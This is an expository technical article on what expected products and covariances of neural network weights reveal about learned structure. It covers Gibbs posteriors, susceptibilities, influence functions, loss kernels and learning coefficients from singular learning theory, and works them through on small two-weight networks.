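# What correlation functions of neural network weights reveal about learned internal structure

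## Expected products of weights: definitions and a worked example

A correlation function is the expected value of a product of two or more fluctuating quantities. Physicists use correlation functions to study magnets and fluids, where nobody can follow each atom but averages over many atoms are easy to measure. Some researchers now compute them for neural networks, with the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) in place of atoms. They hope to learn from these averages how a network represents its data and why it performs well on data it was not trained on.

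A neural network is a function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed and usually nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the neurons in the next layer. We write w for the whole collection of weights. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook that applies methods from physics to neural networks, puts the number of weights in the largest networks of its time at over 100 billion.

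Training starts from random weights and a set of n examples, each a pair of an input and a correct output. The loss on one example measures how far the network's output is from the correct one, and L(w) is the average loss over the whole data distribution, not just the n training examples. A training algorithm changes the weights in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss on a few of the n examples, and ends at some setting w\*. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w\*) is how much the average loss increases when the weights move from w\* to w.

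### What the average runs over

At the end of training, each weight has a single value. If one weight is 0.3 and another is −2, their product is −0.6 and there is nothing to average. An expected product requires a probability distribution over weights. Researchers use three different distributions, and results for one do not automatically hold for the others.

The Gibbs posterior is the distribution over weights proportional to

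exp(−nβL(w)) × prior(w).

The prior is a distribution chosen in advance, often a Gaussian (a bell curve) around zero, and β is the inverse temperature, which controls how strongly the loss affects the probabilities. Settings of the weights with low loss get high probability, and this effect sharpens as nβ grows. At β = 0, the distribution is just the prior. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) takes the formula from statistical mechanics and uses the loss as the energy. When the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior of Bayesian statistics, except that L is an average over the full data distribution. In practice, one has to replace L with the average over the n available examples.

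The experiments in *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks* (2024) sample from this distribution using a Langevin equation, in which each step moves the weights downhill and adds random noise. In the long run, the weights spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

One can also train the same network many times from different random starting weights and average over the results. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* sets out to calculate the resulting distribution of trained weights, which depends on the training algorithm as well as the data. The usual initialization draws each weight independently with mean zero, so the expected product of any two different weights is zero before training, and any correlation afterwards came from training.

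The strong volume hypothesis is that training a network repeatedly would produce weights distributed according to the Gibbs posterior. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) states this hypothesis and describes it as likely false for real networks, though useful as a starting point. In the two-weight network below, the distribution of trained weights differs from the Gibbs posterior.

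The option that requires the least computation is to average within one trained network, either over its neurons or over the entries of one weight matrix. Let W be the matrix of weights between two layers, with one row per neuron of the later layer. The entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the sum, over those neurons, of the product of their weights from inputs i and j. Dividing by the number of neurons gives the average product. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) studies such matrices and their relation to the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to its input. This approach needs no sampler, but it treats neurons as draws from a common distribution, and neurons in a trained network may have quite different functions.

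### Moments and connected correlation functions

Angle brackets ⟨ ⟩ denote an average over whichever distribution is in use. The expected product of k weights is called a k-point function, or a moment in statistics. For example, ⟨w₁⟩ is a one-point function, ⟨w₁w₂⟩ is two-point and ⟨w₁w₂w₃w₄⟩ is four-point. A factor can also be any function of the weights, called an observable, such as the network's loss on one example or its output for one input.

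A large two-point function can be uninteresting. If w₁ is always close to 5 and w₂ always close to 3, then ⟨w₁w₂⟩ is about 15 even when the two fluctuate independently. The connected two-point function removes that part:

⟨w₁w₂⟩ − ⟨w₁⟩⟨w₂⟩.

This is the covariance. At higher orders the principle is the same: a connected k-point function, or cumulant, is what remains of the expected product after one subtracts everything that lower-order connected functions already account for. For four quantities with a distribution that is symmetric under a change of all signs, it is

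⟨w₁w₂w₃w₄⟩ − ⟨w₁w₂⟩⟨w₃w₄⟩ − ⟨w₁w₃⟩⟨w₂w₄⟩ − ⟨w₁w₄⟩⟨w₂w₃⟩.

For a Gaussian distribution, the last three terms exactly cancel the first. A nonzero connected four-point function therefore indicates that the distribution is not Gaussian and that covariances alone do not fully describe it. The sign symmetry also makes every average of an odd number of factors zero, because each contribution is cancelled by another of equal size and opposite sign.

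In principle, the full set of k-point functions characterises the distribution, but nobody can measure them all. A network with a million weights has about 500 billion two-point functions alone, and the higher ones need far more samples to estimate. Most work on real networks therefore correlates a modest number of chosen observables. For instance, *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) computes the covariance between a network's losses on two different examples while the weights vary at low loss.

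### Correlations in data and in activations

Correlation functions are also used in related work to describe quantities other than weights. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, by the philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025), is mainly about correlations in data. It starts from Daniel Ruderman's work on photographs. Ruderman multiplied the log brightness of two pixels a given distance apart and averaged the product over positions, directions and pictures. With the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, Batterman and Woodward also converted a standard set of handwritten digits to black and white and computed how often two, or three, pixels at fixed offsets are all white. The three-point version begins to separate sevens from fours. These statistics are computed from the images alone, without a network. Batterman and Woodward also claim that image-recognition networks succeed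 because they pick up such higher-order correlations, which is a claim about what training puts into the weights.

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) uses correlations of activations rather than weights. It takes the expected product of activations for two inputs, which measures how similar the inputs' activations are at a given depth in the network. Many different sets of weights can produce the same similarity.

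Averages over data and over weights can sit inside one formula, and then it matters to keep them apart. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) considers networks that learn from random grids, where each site is occupied with probability h. It derives how the average of an observable φ responds to a small change in h, a quantity known as a susceptibility. Up to a correction of order 1/n the result is

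−(1/(h(1 − h))) × Cov_w( φ(w), Cov_x( N(x), ℓ(x, w) ) ),

where N(x) is the number of occupied sites in grid x and ℓ(x, w) the loss on it. The inner covariance holds the weights still and runs over grids: does the network do worse on fuller ones? Its value depends on w. The outer covariance then runs over weights, and compares that value with φ.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network in which expected products do something interesting has one input, one hidden neuron without a nonlinearity, and one output:

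f(x) = abx.

Suppose the correct output is x itself, so that the network is right whenever ab = 1. With half the squared error as the loss, and inputs whose mean square is 1, the excess loss is K = (ab − 1)²/2. With β = 1 and a standard Gaussian prior (mean 0, variance 1) on each weight, the Gibbs posterior is proportional to

exp(−n(ab − 1)²/2) × exp(−(a² + b²)/2).

Flipping the signs of both a and b does not change this expression, so ⟨a⟩ = ⟨b⟩ = 0 for any amount of data. The average of each weight alone therefore shows no difference before and after training.

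The product behaves differently. Call it p = ab. Under the prior alone p has the density K₀(|p|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function, a standard tabulated function that falls off steadily from a peak at zero. (K₀ and its companion K₁ have nothing to do with the excess loss K.) Including the data, the density of p is proportional to

K₀(|p|) × exp(−n(p − 1)²/2).

For large n the second factor is a narrow bell around 1 with variance 1/n. Since K₀ slopes downwards at p = 1, it pulls the mean slightly to the left, by 1/n times the slope of log K₀ there. That slope is −K₁(1)/K₀(1) = −0.602/0.421, or about −1.43. So

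⟨ab⟩ ≈ 1 − 1.43/n.

The average product of the two weights is 0 with no data and about 0.986 with 100 examples. What the network learned is visible in this two-point function but not in the one-point functions.

⟨a²⟩ is also a two-point function. As n grows, the posterior collapses onto the curve b = 1/a, where the network makes no error. Every point on that curve fits the data equally well, because multiplying a by any factor and dividing b by the same factor gives the same function. The prior alone therefore determines how the probability spreads along the curve. If we write a² = eᵘ, the density in u is proportional to exp(−cosh u), and the average of eᵘ is again K₁(1)/K₀(1). So ⟨a²⟩ tends to about 1.43, and more data does not change this limit. With a prior variance of 4 instead of 1, the limit is 2.43.

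The connected four-point function of a, a, b and b tends to 1 − 1.43² − 2, about −3.04. This network's posterior never becomes Gaussian in a and b, even with unlimited data, because the values that minimize the loss form a curve rather than a single point.

The large-n limits below add two further distributions to the comparison.

| Distribution | ⟨a⟩ | ⟨a²⟩ | ⟨ab⟩ | ⟨ab⟩ − ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
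| Gibbs posterior, prior variance 1 | 0 | 1.43 | 1 | 1 |
| Gibbs posterior, prior variance 4 | 0 | 2.43 | 1 | 1 |
| Gibbs posterior, prior variance 1, only a, b > 0 | 1.10 | 1.43 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Repeated training from standard Gaussian starts | 0 | 1.30 | 1 | 1 |

The last row assumes gradient descent with very small steps, run until the loss is zero. This keeps a² − b² constant, so each run ends at the one point of the curve (up to the common sign of a and b) that has the same a² − b² as its starting weights. Averaged over runs, the final a² is about 1.30. The Gibbs posterior gives 1.43, even though its prior is the same Gaussian from which the starting weights were drawn. So in this small case, assuming the strong volume hypothesis gives the wrong value for ⟨a²⟩ but causes no error in ⟨ab⟩.

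The row restricted to positive weights is the closest to practice. The curve ab = 1 has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. A sampler started at a trained network on the positive branch will stay there, because to cross to the other it would have to pass through a region where the density is lower by a factor of roughly exp(−n/2). Elliott and Murfet note that work on real networks uses a posterior localised in this way, within a single basin of the loss. Restricting the average changes ⟨a⟩ from 0 to 1.10, and the covariance of a and b from 1 to −0.20. The sign flips because on one branch a larger a must come with a smaller b, whereas over both branches the two weights always share a sign. Since the function is the same in both cases, a positive or negative covariance between two individual weights is not by itself evidence of anything the network has learned.

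Only the ⟨ab⟩ column holds steady, because ab is what Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, calls a distribution-invariant observable, one that takes the same value at any two settings of the weights that make the same predictions. One of his examples is a matrix B = UVᵀ, of which the product ab is the one-by-one case. Functions of B are invariant, but single entries of U and V are not. Another example is a layer of hidden neurons. Exchanging two neurons along with all their connections changes no prediction, so the weights of "neuron 7" have no meaning unless something distinguishes that neuron from the others. Averages unchanged by such symmetries describe the learned function, while other averages also depend on the prior, the starting weights or the branch the sampler is on.

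Connected functions of invariant observables are also safe. In *Expectations and the Exceptional Divisor*, Gerraty and Murfet (2025) multiply the network's errors on two inputs x and y and average the product over the posterior. For f(x) = abx, this average is xy⟨(ab − 1)²⟩, or xy/n to leading order. The covariance of the losses on x and y, which Adam and colleagues use, is x²y²/(2n²) to leading order. Neither leading term depends on the prior's width or on the branch. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) goes further and makes functions the basic objects of the theory, so weights matter only through how many weight settings produce each function.

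### Whether a network generalises, and how

A network generalises if its error stays low on new data from the same source. The two-weight network does, because its expected excess error is ⟨K⟩ ≈ 1/(2n), where the factor 1/2 is the network's learning coefficient, a measure of its effective complexity. This error doesn't show what structure inside the network is responsible for the generalisation. *Kernel shape renormalization* makes the same distinction. Its generalisation loss measures how well a network predicts but gives no insight into the hidden representation of the training examples.

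A network with two hidden neurons, f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, can compute the same function in different ways. In one trained network, a₁b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0, so neuron 1 produces the entire output. In another, a₁b₁ = a₂b₂ = 1/2, so each neuron produces half of it. Both networks compute f(x) = x, so no test of their predictions can tell them apart.

By Plummer's definition, a distribution-invariant observable depends only on the network's predictions, so it must take the same value for both networks. Applied strictly, the invariance rule keeps arbitrary choices of scale from affecting the averages, but it also keeps the averages from reflecting the difference in the networks' internal structure.

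Averages of invariant observables can still depend on how the weights are arranged. A network with a single weight, f(x) = cx, learns the same function from the same data, but with the same prior its average slope is 1 − 1/n, compared with 1 − 1.43/n for the product ab. This difference is small and shrinks as data accumulate. It also depends on the prior's width, and with variance 4 the coefficients 1 and 1.43 become 0.25 and 0.61.

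The other reply is to relax the rule and vary only one part of the network, keeping the rest at its trained values. *Structural Inference* (2025) calls such a part a component. In a language model, it might be a single attention head, a unit that passes information between positions in the text. In the example, the component can be the weight a₂. If neuron 2 is idle, with b₂ = 0, changing a₂ has no effect and the average excess loss is exactly zero. If neuron 2 contributes half the function, the average is about 1/(2n), regardless of how its share is split between a₂ and b₂. This average distinguishes the two networks without depending on the scale of the weights.

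It has a drawback, however. In a network without nonlinearities, one can gradually shift computation from neuron 1 to neuron 2 without ever raising the loss, so how the two neurons divide it is as arbitrary as the split between a and b was. Nonlinear neurons remove much of that freedom. How much remains in a given network determines whether a measurement on one component reflects something the network learned or where its training run happened to stop.

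## Covariances and the shape of the loss at an ordinary minimum

Suppose the loss L has a lowest point w\* and rises in every direction away from it. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L at w\*, then has only positive eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d, where d is the number of weights. Each h_i measures how sharply the loss curves along one direction. Neural networks generally do not meet this condition, because their loss stays flat in some directions. The case is still useful because every covariance has an explicit formula in the derivatives of the loss, so we can see which features of the loss a given measurement depends on.

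### How an average responds to a change in the data

Let q be the distribution of the training data and q′ some other distribution. In *Structural Inference*, for example, q is a broad collection of text and q′ might be code from GitHub. If a fraction ε of the data comes from q′, the average loss becomes

L_ε(w) = L(w) + ε ΔL(w), with ΔL = L′ − L,

where L′ is the average loss on q′. The Gibbs posterior changes along with the loss, and so does the average of any observable φ. The susceptibility of φ is the rate of this change divided by t = nβ:

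χ = (1/t) × d⟨φ⟩/dε at ε = 0.

This looks as if one would have to sample two posteriors, one for each mixture, and compare them. One is enough. The average is a ratio N/Z, where N is the integral of φ × exp(−tL_ε) × prior over all weights and Z is the same integral without φ. Differentiating exp(−tL_ε) with respect to ε multiplies it by −tΔL. At ε = 0 this gives N′/Z = −t⟨φ ΔL⟩ and Z′/Z = −t⟨ΔL⟩, and the quotient rule combines them:

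d⟨φ⟩/dε = N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z) = −t(⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩).

The bracket is a covariance, so

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL].

Physicists call this the fluctuation–dissipation theorem and use it to predict a magnet's response to a weak field from how its magnetisation fluctuates without one. Elliott and Murfet point out that statisticians have their own version, which goes back at least to work by Gustafson in 1996. The minus sign arises because, if φ tends to be high at weight settings where the loss on the new data is high, adding some of that data moves probability away from those settings and lowers the average of φ.

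The derivation assumed nothing about curvature or the size of t, so the identity is exact and also holds for losses with flat directions. However, it gives only the first-order response, and it describes the posterior, which may differ from what a training algorithm would produce on the new data. It also assumes that φ stays fixed as ε changes. If φ depends on the data mixture, there is an additional term ⟨dφ/dε⟩/t. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* uses an observable of this kind, the loss at the same occupation probability h that it varies, and allows for a correction of order 1/n. At an ordinary minimum the covariance is usually also of order 1/t, so this correction may not be negligible.

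The shift can also be towards a single example z. Giving z more weight takes weight away from all the other data, so ΔL becomes ℓ_z − L, where ℓ_z is the loss on z. The per-example susceptibility is

χ_z = −Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L].

The per-example susceptibility averages to zero over the training distribution. Averaging it over any other distribution q′ gives the susceptibility to q′, so the per-example values determine the first-order response to any change in the data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the same definition to shifts in the preference data for reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them.

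### Covariances at large t

When t is large, the posterior is close to a Gaussian centred on w\* with covariance matrix H⁻¹/t. Over such a small region most observables are nearly linear in the weights, and only their gradients ∇φ and ∇ψ at w\* matter. The covariance of two observables is then

Cov[φ, ψ] = (1/t) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ψ + terms of order 1/t².

This is the first term of what mathematicians call a Laplace expansion. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H it becomes a sum over directions:

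Cov[φ, ψ] ≈ (1/t) Σ_i (∂_iφ)(∂_iψ)/h_i.

The flattest directions dominate this sum. If two directions have h = 10 and h = 0.1, and two observables have slope 1 along both, the first direction contributes 0.1/t and the second contributes 10/t, or 99% of the total. The posterior's spread along direction i is 1/√(t h_i), so the weights vary most in the directions where the loss rises most slowly. An example z therefore has a large susceptibility if some change to the weights alters the loss on z without much affecting the loss on everything else.

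What counts as flattest depends on the units of the weights, but the covariance does not. Measuring a weight in units ten times smaller divides its h by 100 and each slope by 10, so the ratio in the sum stays the same.

The formula also has an older meaning. Since the 1970s statisticians have asked how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more. At the minimum of L_ε the gradient is zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε gives H × dw\*/dε + ∇ΔL = 0, so the minimum moves at the rate −H⁻¹∇ΔL and the value of φ there changes at the rate

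−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ΔL.

This is the classical influence function. It equals t times the leading term of the susceptibility, so to leading order the posterior average of φ changes just as the value of φ at the minimum does.

The classical formula requires the inverse of H, which does not exist for neural networks because H has zero eigenvalues. For a large model, H is also too big to compute. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) instead defines influence by the covariance, which requires no inverse. It also multiplies the posterior by exp(−γ|w − w\*|²/2) to keep the weights near the trained network. With this factor, direction i contributes (∂_iφ)(∂_iψ)/(t h_i + γ) to the leading term. The older remedy of "damping", which adds a constant to every eigenvalue of H before inverting it, has the same form.

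The factor weakens the claim that flat directions dominate. Once h_i falls well below γ/t, direction i's contribution levels off at (∂_iφ)(∂_iψ)/γ. The experimenter therefore decides how much the flattest directions count by choosing γ.

### The average excess loss

The simplest average to take at an ordinary minimum is that of the excess loss itself. Near w\*, K is approximately ½ Σ_i h_i u_i², where u_i is the displacement along direction i. The average of u_i² is 1/(t h_i). Each direction therefore contributes ½ h_i × 1/(t h_i) = 1/(2t), whatever its curvature, since the weights move less in a steep direction but each movement costs more. Adding up the d directions gives

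t⟨K⟩ → d/2 as t → ∞.

So at leading order, the average excess loss measures only the number of weights, not how the loss curves or what the network has learned.

The same number, d/2, appears in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for comparing statistical models that penalizes a model with d parameters by (d/2) log n. This is because the derivative of log Z with respect to t is −⟨K⟩ when L(w\*) = 0, so if ⟨K⟩ is close to d/(2t), log Z falls like (d/2) log t.

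The two-weight network f(x) = abx doesn't obey this rule. Its limit is 1/2 rather than 1, because the flat direction along the curve ab = 1 contributes nothing.

### Why third derivatives appear first in the response of the excess loss

⟨K⟩ is uninformative at leading order, but its response to the data can still be interesting. The 1/t formula gives zero for this response because the gradient of K vanishes at its minimum w\*, so we need the 1/t² term.

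There is a short way to do this. Differentiate ⟨ψ⟩ with respect to t instead of ε, with the same quotient rule as before. The result is

Cov[K, ψ] = −d⟨ψ⟩/dt.

At large t the average of ψ has the form ψ(w\*) + c/t + …, and minus its derivative is c/t². The covariance with the excess loss is therefore c/t², where c is the first correction to the average of ψ. For a uniform prior, the expansion in Elliott and Murfet gives

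c = ½ Σ_i (∂_i²ψ)/h_i − ½ Σ_i (∂_iψ/h_i) Σ_j T_ijj/h_j.

Here T_ijj is the third derivative of L, taken once along direction i and twice along direction j. The first sum comes from the curvature of ψ. If ψ curves upward, fluctuations to either side raise its average. The second sum comes from a shift in the average position of the weights. A quadratic loss is symmetric about w\*, so the weights spend equal time on both sides. Third derivatives are the lowest-order terms that can make the loss asymmetric, and the weights then spend more time on the side where the loss rises more slowly. Fourth derivatives first enter this covariance at order 1/t³.

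A loss with one weight shows the sizes involved. Let L = w² + w³/6 + w⁴/24 and t = 100, with a uniform prior. The minimum is at w = 0, where h = 2 and T = 1. The cubic term makes the loss rise faster to the right of the minimum than to the left, so the average of w should be slightly negative.

| Quantity | Leading term | Value at t = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ⟨w⟩ | −T/(2h²t) | −0.00125 |
| Variance of w | 1/(ht) | 0.005 |
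| Cov[w², w] | −2T/(h³t²) | −2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Connected three-point function of w | −T/(h³t²) | −1.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cov[K, w] | −T/(2h²t²) | −1.25 × 10⁻⁵ |

These leading terms are accurate. Including the next order changes the mean from −0.00125 to −0.001248, and t⟨K⟩ is 0.49995, compared with a limit of 0.5.

The connected three-point function accounts for only half of Cov[w², w]. The covariance equals the connected three-point function plus 2m times the variance, where m is the mean of w. The second term is 2 × (−0.00125) × 0.005, which is also −1.25 × 10⁻⁵. The first term comes from the distribution's asymmetry, and the second arises because the mean has moved away from zero, where w² is smallest.

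A Gaussian centred on w\* captures neither effect, because it is symmetric and the average of w³ is zero. The appendix of Kreer and colleagues uses such a Gaussian to calculate corrections to the influence function, so its expansion includes a term from the curvatures of the two observables but omits the third derivatives of the loss, which contribute at the same order.

The effect is also hard to measure. In the example, the correlation between w² and w is only about −0.05, so it takes roughly 400 independent samples just to reduce the statistical error to the same size.

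For a network, the natural choice of ψ is the loss on one example relative to the average, ℓ_z − L. Write s_i = (∂_i²ℓ_z − h_i)/h_i for the relative amount by which the loss on z curves more than the average loss along direction i. Then

Cov[K, ℓ_z − L] ≈ (1/(2t²)) × [ Σ_i s_i − Σ_i (∂_iℓ_z/h_i) Σ_j T_ijj/h_j ].

Elliott and Murfet focus on the second sum, which links each example to the directions in which the loss is lopsided. They argue that the first sum carries no structural information, because it averages to zero over the data. They conclude that the patterns *Structural Inference* found in a small language model are direct evidence of nonzero third derivatives.

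That conclusion seems too strong. A quantity that averages to zero over examples can still vary a lot between them. One case is a straight line f(x) = wx, fitted with half the squared error as the loss and inputs whose mean square is 1. The loss is exactly quadratic, so T = 0, yet the covariance for an input x is (x² − 1)/(2t²), which is 4/t² for x = 3 and −1/(2t²) for x = 0. With many inputs per example, the same term distinguishes examples with unusual inputs. A pattern across examples can therefore come from per-example curvature alone, and attributing it to third derivatives would require estimating the two sums separately.

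Third derivatives also depend on the choice of coordinates. As Elliott and Murfet acknowledge, near an ordinary minimum a smooth change of coordinates makes the loss exactly quadratic and removes T. The posterior averages do not change, because a prior that was uniform in the old coordinates is no longer uniform in the new ones, and its slope produces part of the effect that T produced before. A different prior can also cancel the effect of T. In the one-weight example, a prior proportional to exp(w/4) near the minimum would bring ⟨w⟩ back to zero at order 1/t. The localising factor of Kreer and colleagues has no slope at w\* and adds nothing at this order, but using it still means choosing which coordinates to treat as natural. Covariances of order 1/t are more robust, since their leading term doesn't depend on which smooth prior is used.

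### Covariances between examples

The choice of φ determines what a susceptibility measures. If φ is the loss on a second example z′, the covariance Cov[ℓ_z, ℓ_z′] is the loss kernel of Adam and colleagues. They often divide it by the two standard deviations to get a correlation between −1 and 1, so that examples with very variable losses do not dominate. The Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues is the same covariance with a minus sign, and it gives the rate at which the average loss on z′ changes as z gains weight in training. A positive covariance means that giving z more weight in training lowers the average loss on z′.

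Kreer and colleagues want to use the covariance to trace a network's behaviour back to particular training examples. Adam and colleagues let z and z′ be any two inputs, including ones the network never trained on, and take a large covariance as evidence that the network handles them in similar ways.

At an ordinary minimum, the leading term of the covariance between ℓ_z and ℓ_z′ is (1/t) ∇ℓ_zᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z′. This term vanishes when the network fits every example perfectly, because each ℓ_z then has a minimum at w\*. The classical influence function is also zero in that case, but the covariance still has a term of order 1/t² from the curvatures of the two losses. For f(x) = abx, this term is the x²y²/(2n²) from the previous section.

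Adam and colleagues prove that the kernel reflects internal structure in one case, where two tasks use separate sets of weights. Suppose the loss on one task depends only on the weights w_A, and the loss on the other only on w_B. The total loss is then a function of w_A plus a function of w_B, so the posterior is a product and the two sets of weights fluctuate independently. The covariance between an example of one task and an example of the other is therefore exactly zero.

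A covariance near zero does not establish separate mechanisms, although it would be expected from them. Suppose two weights have equal curvature, and the losses on two examples have slopes (1, 1) and (1, −1) in those weights. Both losses depend on both weights, but the leading covariance is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Adam and colleagues also doubt that real networks keep their mechanisms in disjoint sets of weights, at least before some change of coordinates.

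### Covariances between examples and components

The loss kernel involves no particular part of the network. To connect examples with parts, *Structural Inference* uses components. With u for the weights outside a component C, its observable is

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u\*) × [L(w) − L(w\*)].

The delta function δ is zero unless the outside weights have exactly their trained values u\*, so only the component can vary. The susceptibility matrix has one row per component and one column per example, with entries

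X_Cz = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_z − L].

*Structural Inference* subtracts each component's average over examples, then interprets a negative entry as "expression", because changes to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on z, as they would if the component helped to predict z. It interprets a positive entry as "suppression", because damaging the component tends to make the correct continuation more likely.

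The delta function complicates this reading. The average of φ_C is the product of the posterior density at u = u\* and the average excess loss when only the component varies, and both factors depend on the data. When an example constrains the outside weights more tightly, the density at u\* rises and so does the entry for C, even if C is unrelated to that example.

This effect can be large. Suppose L is exactly quadratic and its curvature does not mix the component's weights with the others. Apart from a constant that depends only on the component, the entry works out as

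(1/t²) × [ (d_C/4) Σ_outside s_i − ½ Σ_inside s_i ],

where d_C is the number of weights in the component and s_i is the relative curvature from before. For a component with 1,000 weights, the coefficient of each outside direction is 250, and that of each inside direction is −½. Since most of the network lies outside any one component, the rows for different components would look much alike.

In practice, researchers standardise the matrix before they interpret it. Elliott and Murfet describe a procedure that first subtracts each component's mean over examples and divides by its standard deviation. This removes the constant, which nobody computes and which differs between components. The procedure then subtracts each example's mean over all components, which removes most of any pattern the components share. The resulting entries show how components differ in their response to an example,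 so an entry's sign no longer has a meaning for one component alone.

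## Correlation functions where the loss is flat in some directions

The covariance formulas for an ordinary minimum contain H⁻¹, which generally does not exist for a neural network. Take a network with one neuron, f(x) = a tanh(cx + b), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function, and suppose the correct output is always zero. The network is right whenever a = 0, whatever the values of c and b. At such a point H has one positive eigenvalue and two zero eigenvalues. *Observable Geometry of Singular Statistical Models* (2026) points out that c and b have no first-order effect on the output there but still affect it through products such as a(c − c₀), where c₀ is the current value of c. A quadratic approximation to the loss leaves out these products.

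Models whose loss is flat in some directions are called singular. Adam and colleagues define them very roughly as models in which different weights can give the same predictions, and note that this includes virtually any network architecture. The definition is rough because swapping two neurons also leaves the predictions unchanged, but leads to a separate minimum and creates no flat direction. Flat directions come from continuous changes to the weights that preserve the predictions. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and otherwise passes the input through, so multiplying its incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. Carroll works out all the symmetries of this kind for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

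The partition function Z(t) is the average of exp(−tK) over the prior. Its standard approximation has the square root of the determinant of H in the denominator. If H has a zero eigenvalue, the approximation is infinite, although Z never exceeds 1. *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2023) concludes that neither this approximation nor division by the determinant is appropriate for neural networks.

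Covariances don't have this problem, as long as the prior keeps the weights from spreading out indefinitely. Elliott and Murfet therefore propose restating arguments about curvature in terms of covariances. But the covariances behave differently at large t. If an observable varies along the lowest-loss set, its average can depend on the prior even in the limit, as ⟨a²⟩ did for f(x) = abx. Elliott and Murfet recommend observables that are zero on the whole lowest-loss set. The excess loss K is zero there by definition. The loss on one example, minus its trained value, is also zero there if all the lowest-loss weights give the same predictions.

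### From volumes to the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces curvature with volume. Let V(s) be the prior probability that the excess loss is at most s. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives its form for small s:

V(s) ≈ constant × s^λ × (log 1/s)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. At an ordinary minimum with d weights, the region K ≤ s is an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √s, so its volume is proportional to s^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. A smaller λ means more nearby weight settings fit almost perfectly.

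The derivative of V(s), written v(s), is the density of states, a physicist's term for how many configurations there are at each energy. Two integrals of it matter here:

Z(t) = ∫ exp(−ts) v(s) ds  and  ζ(α) = ∫ s^α v(s) ds.

The second, the zeta function, is also the average of K(w)^α over the prior. If v(s) = s^(λ−1) for s between 0 and 1, then ζ(α) = 1/(α + λ), which has a pole at α = −λ, meaning that it becomes infinite there. An extra factor of log(1/s) in v(s) changes this to 1/(α + λ)², which has a double pole. The pole closest to zero therefore gives λ, and its order gives m. For the same v(s), Z(t) falls like t^(−λ)(log t)^(m−1). Watanabe finds the poles of ζ, which determine v(s) near zero and hence Z(t) at large t.

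Finding the poles is easy if K is a product of powers. For one coordinate u, the integral of u^(2kα + j) from 0 to 1 is 1/(2kα + j + 1), with a pole at α = −(j + 1)/(2k). The loss of a network is rarely a product of powers, but Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities provides a change of coordinates w = g(u) that makes it one locally:

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d).

The change of coordinates also multiplies volumes by a factor that behaves like |u₁^(j₁) ⋯ u_d^(j_d)|. λ is the smallest value of (j_i + 1)/(2k_i) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this minimum at the same point. In *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning*, Lin describes such integrals as the theory's main point of contact with algebraic geometry.

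K = a² + b² is a sum, so it needs such a change of coordinates. Set a = v and b = vc, so that c is the slope of the line from the origin to (a, b). Then K = v²(1 + c²), and the factor 1 + c² can be ignored because it is never zero. The change multiplies areas by |v|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as expected for two weights. The point a = b = 0 becomes the line v = 0, which has one point for each direction through the origin except the vertical, which a second patch covers. The exceptional divisor is the set of all surfaces on which K is zero in the new coordinates.

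### Two losses worked out

K = a²b² is already a product of powers. Up to a constant, it is the excess loss of f(x) = abx when the correct output is zero. The network is right on both axes, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. With a uniform prior on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1,

ζ(α) = 1/(2α + 1)².

There is a double pole at −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas half the number of weights is 1.

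For K = a⁴b², an example that Gerraty and Murfet use, the same calculation gives

ζ(α) = 1/((4α + 1)(2α + 1)).

The pole closest to zero is at −1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The exact volumes show how much the difference in λ matters.

| Excess loss K | λ | m | V(s) | V(0.0001) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | πs/4 | 0.00008 |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | √s (1 + ½ log(1/s)) | 0.056 |
| a⁴b² | 1/4 | 1 | 2s^(1/4) − s^(1/2) | 0.19 |

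Fewer than one in ten thousand of the weight settings have a loss below 0.0001 at the ordinary minimum, compared with almost one in five for K = a⁴b².

The average excess loss is now t⟨K⟩ → λ instead of d/2. Elliott and Murfet give the error in this limit as of order 1/log t, which is very slow. For K = a²b² the value is close to

t⟨K⟩ ≈ 1/2 − 1/(log t + 1.96),

or 0.35 at t = 100 and 0.44 at t = 1,000,000. Anyone who estimates λ from this average at a realistic t will get a number that is noticeably too low if m is greater than 1.

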